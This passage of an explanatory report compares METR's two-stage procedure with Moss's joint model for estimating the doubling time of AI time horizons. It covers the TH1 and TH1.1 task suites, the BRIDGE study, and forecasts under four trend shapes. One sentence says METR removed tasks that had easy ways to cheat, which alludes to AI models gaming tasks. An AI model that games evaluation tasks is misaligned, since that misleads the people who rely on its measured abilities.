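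A joint model of this kind needs information from outside the AI results about the noise in the human times, because with one listed time per task, an error in that time looks the same as a real task effect. In the discussion of the post, Moss expected the priors to determine most of the answer if the analyst had only the published average times. METR's data include repeated human attempts, which let the analyst measure the noise separately. Moss also expected the gap between typical and marginal horizons to narrow, because some of the apparent spread in difficulty would turn out to be noise in the times.

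Korenblit built a version of this model and first set the standard deviation of the noise in researchers' estimates to 0.8. He then raised it to 1.25 to match Barry's recollection of how inaccurate the estimates were, but this made little difference to his results. METR's value of 1.05 is between the two, so the exact value may matter less than whether the model allows for noise at all.

People's failed attempts could add more information. If someone works on a task for ten hours without finishing, it would take them more than ten hours, so a joint model could use the probability that their time exceeds ten hours. METR's March note lists failed human attempts among the things its analysis does not yet account for.

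## What trends have the two procedures found?

The two procedures give almost the same doubling time on similar data. For AI models released since 2023 and tested on TH1.1, METR's two-stage procedure gives 131 days and Moss's joint model gives 4.3 months, or about 131 days. METR's figures, all from the two-stage procedure, range from 89 to 212 days depending on the tasks and the starting year, so the choice of data has so far mattered much more than the choice of procedure.

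### METR's doubling times

The first row of the table comes from the original paper by Kwa and colleagues, the second from its revised version, and the rest from METR's January 2026 announcement of TH1.1. The last column converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Data | AI models released | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | Since 2019 | 212 | 171 to 249 | 3.3 times |
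| Revised paper | Since 2019 | 207 | 166 to 240 | 3.4 times |
| TH1 | Since 2019 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | Since 2019 | 196 | Not given | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 | Not given | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 | Not given | 17 times |

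The trend since 2019 has changed little as METR has added AI models. The revised paper includes o3, whose time horizon lies above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that growth may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

Fits to short periods are much less stable. In early work for the original paper, METR found a doubling time of about six months using nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months using only those from 2024. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no forecast from such data would be robust, so they wrote the very short SWAA tasks, which let them measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the trend back to 2019. The original paper puts the doubling time for 2024 alone at 104 days and the revised version puts it at 143, although both use the same three collections of tasks.

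The January doubling times are probably slightly too short because of the regularization mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March. But *The Customer Is the Builder* refitted the line to METR's horizons in October 2026, leaving out values above 16 hours, and found a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The correction and the AI models added during 2026 together barely changed the January result.

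METR last added to the TH1.1 series in May 2026. A doubling time estimated from its enlarged November suite would reflect different tasks as well as newer AI models.

### How new tasks changed the trend

Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Early horizons fell and most later ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. Part of the change could have come from METR's new testing software or from fitting the line to a slightly different set of AI models, but neither explains most of it.

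METR tested three AI models with both sets of tasks and both kinds of software, so the effect of the tasks can be separated from the effect of the software. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| AI model | TH1 tasks, old software | TH1 tasks, new software | TH1.1 tasks, old software | TH1.1 tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
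| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old software, o3's horizon was 3.4 doublings above GPT-4o's on the TH1 tasks and 4.3 on the TH1.1 tasks. Changing the tasks therefore widened the gap by about 0.9 doublings, compared with about 0.3 from changing only the software.

Most of the difference remains when the same AI models are used on both suites, as the fall from 182 to 152 days in the six-model example showed. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on short tasks and GPT-5's on long ones, so the line gets steeper when the short tasks are harder and the long tasks are easier.

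The joint model's formula for the doubling time, $\gamma \ln 2/\delta$, describes the same effect. Growth in ability, $\delta$, does not depend on how long the tasks take people, so a 16% shorter doubling time for the six AI models means that the difficulty slope, $\gamma$, is about 16% lower on TH1.1 than on TH1. Fitting a joint model to each suite separately would probably also give two different doubling times.

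METR attributes the probable shift in difficulty to the lack of a rigid rule for selecting tasks. It removed or rewrote tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. It also added many long tasks with estimated human completion times, and if those estimates are too high, they would shorten the doubling time. METR has not tested how much each of these changes contributed.

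The larger suite, TH1.1, measures strong AI models more precisely. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR considered this improvement worth a small change in what the trend measures.

Errors in human times had a similar effect on another set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the two-stage procedure to SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. The human times are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors take longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest problems. The low estimates make the horizons of weaker AI models too short, so growth looks faster than it was.

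### Results from fits that share task difficulties

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's straight-line trend has a 95% interval for the doubling time of 3.7 to 5.1 months, or about 113 to 155 days. The trend is fitted to the TH1.1 runs, in which the newest AI model is GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Moss's estimate agrees with METR's 131 days. This is the closest available comparison of the two procedures, but it isn't controlled. Moss used every AI model in the TH1.1 data, while METR fitted its line only to frontier models, and METR's January horizons still had the regularization mistake. Moss's statistical model also differs from METR's in its curves, task effects and treatment of scatter. Some of these differences might cancel out. No published analysis appears to have applied both procedures to the same runs, AI models and release dates with the same straight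 trend.

Nguyen and Fithian don't report a doubling time, but their rescaled abilities match METR's log horizons so closely that a straight line fitted to them would have a slope within a few percent of METR's.

This means that estimating task difficulties from all AI models' results hardly changes the relative gaps between the AI models. The comparison does not test the conversion into minutes, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale that best matched METR's horizons. If the two procedures gave clearly different doubling times for the same AI models, the most likely causes would be the difficulty slope and how each procedure fits the trend.

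Liu and colleagues report a longer doubling time of about six months in *BRIDGE*, which combines METR's TH1 tasks with four other benchmarks. For 80% horizons, the text gives a doubling time of about six months, but the plot's caption gives seven. The plots have bands from resampling the frontier AI models 2,000 times, but they do not include uncertainty in model abilities, task difficulties or the conversion into minutes. Liu and colleagues do not give a numerical interval.

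Liu and colleagues describe their result as an independent reproduction of METR's exponential growth. It is only partly independent, because the human times and all the results for the earliest AI models come from METR. The results for AI models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet come entirely from other benchmarks, so the similar growth rate is useful evidence that the trend is not specific to METR's tasks.

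It also makes the trend depend on how well the benchmarks connect. The original GPT-4 has results only on METR's tasks, and GPT-5 has none on them. Placing the old and new AI models on one scale depends on just six models that attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks take people less than an hour by BRIDGE's estimates.

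This may be why the best horizon in BRIDGE is only about two hours, while METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes on TH1 and 320 on TH1.1. Underestimating the newest horizons would make the estimated doubling time too long.

The doubling time also depends on the line that converts difficulty into minutes. Fitting that line in the same direction as Moss does would shorten the doubling time to a little under five months.

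The different task sets can explain the remaining gap between BRIDGE and Moss. BRIDGE uses the TH1 tasks, on which METR found doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 165 days since 2023. At the 80% level, the BRIDGE trend starts with GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and has a doubling time of six months, or about 183 days, which is between METR's two figures. Moss used TH1.1, on which METR's procedure also finds faster growth than on TH1.

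### Four shapes of growth

A doubling time is constant only if the trend is straight on a log scale. Moss also fitted three curved trends to the TH1.1 data. In the quadratic trend, ability grows faster every year. In the power law, growth can speed up or slow down, depending on the exponent. The saturating trend is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a maximum ability.

All four trends fitted about equally well. Moss scored each trend by predicting every result from the others and adding up the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.067 for every trend.

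The forecasts were very different. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year target relates to when AI can automate coding in forecasts by the group AI Futures.

| Trend | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
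| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line reaches a one-month horizon 10 months later than the quadratic, and a 125-year horizon 31 months later. The two horizons are about 10.6 doublings apart. The straight line takes 46 months to cover that gap, at 4.3 months per doubling, while the quadratic takes 25 months because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

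Moss's "month" seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, while Kwa and colleagues use a working month of 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 and doubling every 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, a year earlier than Moss's date. The two definitions of a month differ by about two doublings, so comparing the two sets of forecasts requires a correction.

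Faster growth also makes the choice between typical and marginal 80% horizons less important. The marginal horizon reaches one month 11 months later than the typical horizon under the quadratic trend, and 20 months later under the straight-line trend.

### How strong is the test between shapes?

Similar scores are weak evidence that the four shapes describe growth equally well. Tests of this kind usually leave out one result at a time. If the test leaves out GPT-5's result on one task, GPT-5's results on the other 227 tasks still determine its ability quite precisely, so the trend has almost no effect on the prediction. Leaving out all of an AI model's results and predicting them from its release date would test the trend more directly. Leaving out the newest AI models would be the most informative, but there are so few of them that even this test would be noisy.

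Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had left out the older data. He expected that if the results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 were included, a straight line or a power law that curves up slightly would fit best, and the other shapes would fit badly.

Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data. Their scores were even closer together, within about 3 points, with Brier scores around 0.064. Moss replied that the overall results had hardly changed and that using only TH1.1 was probably better anyway.

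One reason for that preference is that growth in the longer series visibly sped up around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and a single smooth curve does not easily fit this bend. Moss thought that two straight lines joined at about the release of o1 looked better than one line on METR's original plots, but did not fit a two-line trend because the program takes a long time to run. The four trends that Moss did fit are all smooth, so their scores may be similar because they all miss the bend by about the same amount.

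Moss also tried a trend in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. The power law gave a clearer result, with an exponent above 1, so growth in log horizons appears to have sped up.

METR rejects an S-shaped curve for horizons because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Moss's saturating trend fits past data about as well as the other trends, but its ceiling may still be poorly estimated.

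### Shorter windows and curved trends

Two-stage analyses usually handle a bend in the trend by fitting a new straight line to recent AI models. On TH1.1, starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time from 131 to 89 days. A quadratic or power law instead fits the bend with an upward curve. Extending the new line keeps growth at its recent rate, whereas the quadratic implies that growth will keep getting faster.

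Changing the window can affect a forecast even more than changing the shape. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is 7.1 doublings below a calendar month. Starting from that horizon, METR's doubling times for TH1.1 give these dates:

| Trend fitted to AI models since | Doubling time (days) | Horizon reaches 730 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | September 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 | June 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 | August 2027 |

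The dates span 25 months, while those from Moss's straight and quadratic trends are 10 months apart. Kwa and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the date for their working month of 167 hours. Their central estimate from the full trend was mid-2029, but using only the 2024 and 2025 trend could bring it forward to early 2027.

The six AI models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 show why the data cannot settle the choice. A least-squares quadratic through their log horizons is

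$$\log_2 h = 1.80 + 4.54x + 2.24x^2$$

where $h$ is in minutes and $x$ is the time since GPT-4's release in thousands of days. Between March 2023 and November 2025, this curve and the straight line are never more than 0.35 doublings apart. That is less than the standard error of any of the six horizons. The quadratic reduces the sum of squared distances from 0.46 to 0.30, but if growth were really a straight line with random scatter, adding the curve would help this much about 30% of the time.

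When extrapolated, the quadratic reaches a 730-hour horizon in September 2027 and the straight line reaches it in December 2028. The 15-month difference comes from the quadratic's squared term, which the past data barely constrain.

A joint model would face the same problem. It can use the test runs more efficiently and include the uncertainty in each ability, but its forecast beyond the last release date still depends on the assumed trend. Its interval covers uncertainty about the trend's parameters but not about its shape. Moss's average date for a 125-year horizon under the quadratic trend is December 2029, well outside the straight line's 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033.

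An analyst could combine several shapes by giving each a probability. Moss gives the quadratic and the power law equal weights and gets an average date of about April 2031 for a 125-year marginal 80% horizon. This method makes the uncertainty about the shape explicit, but when the shapes fit the data about equally well, the weights come mostly from the analyst's prior beliefs.

Newer AI models can gradually provide the missing evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the straight line through the six earlier AI models predicts a horizon of 6.7 hours and the quadratic predicts 9.2. METR's estimate of 12 hours is closer to the quadratic, but the interval around that estimate includes both predictions, and correcting for noise in the human times would put the estimate between the two predictions. For Claude Mythos Preview, the straight line predicts about 8 hours and the quadratic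 about 12. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours slightly favours the quadratic, although the straight line's prediction is uncertain.
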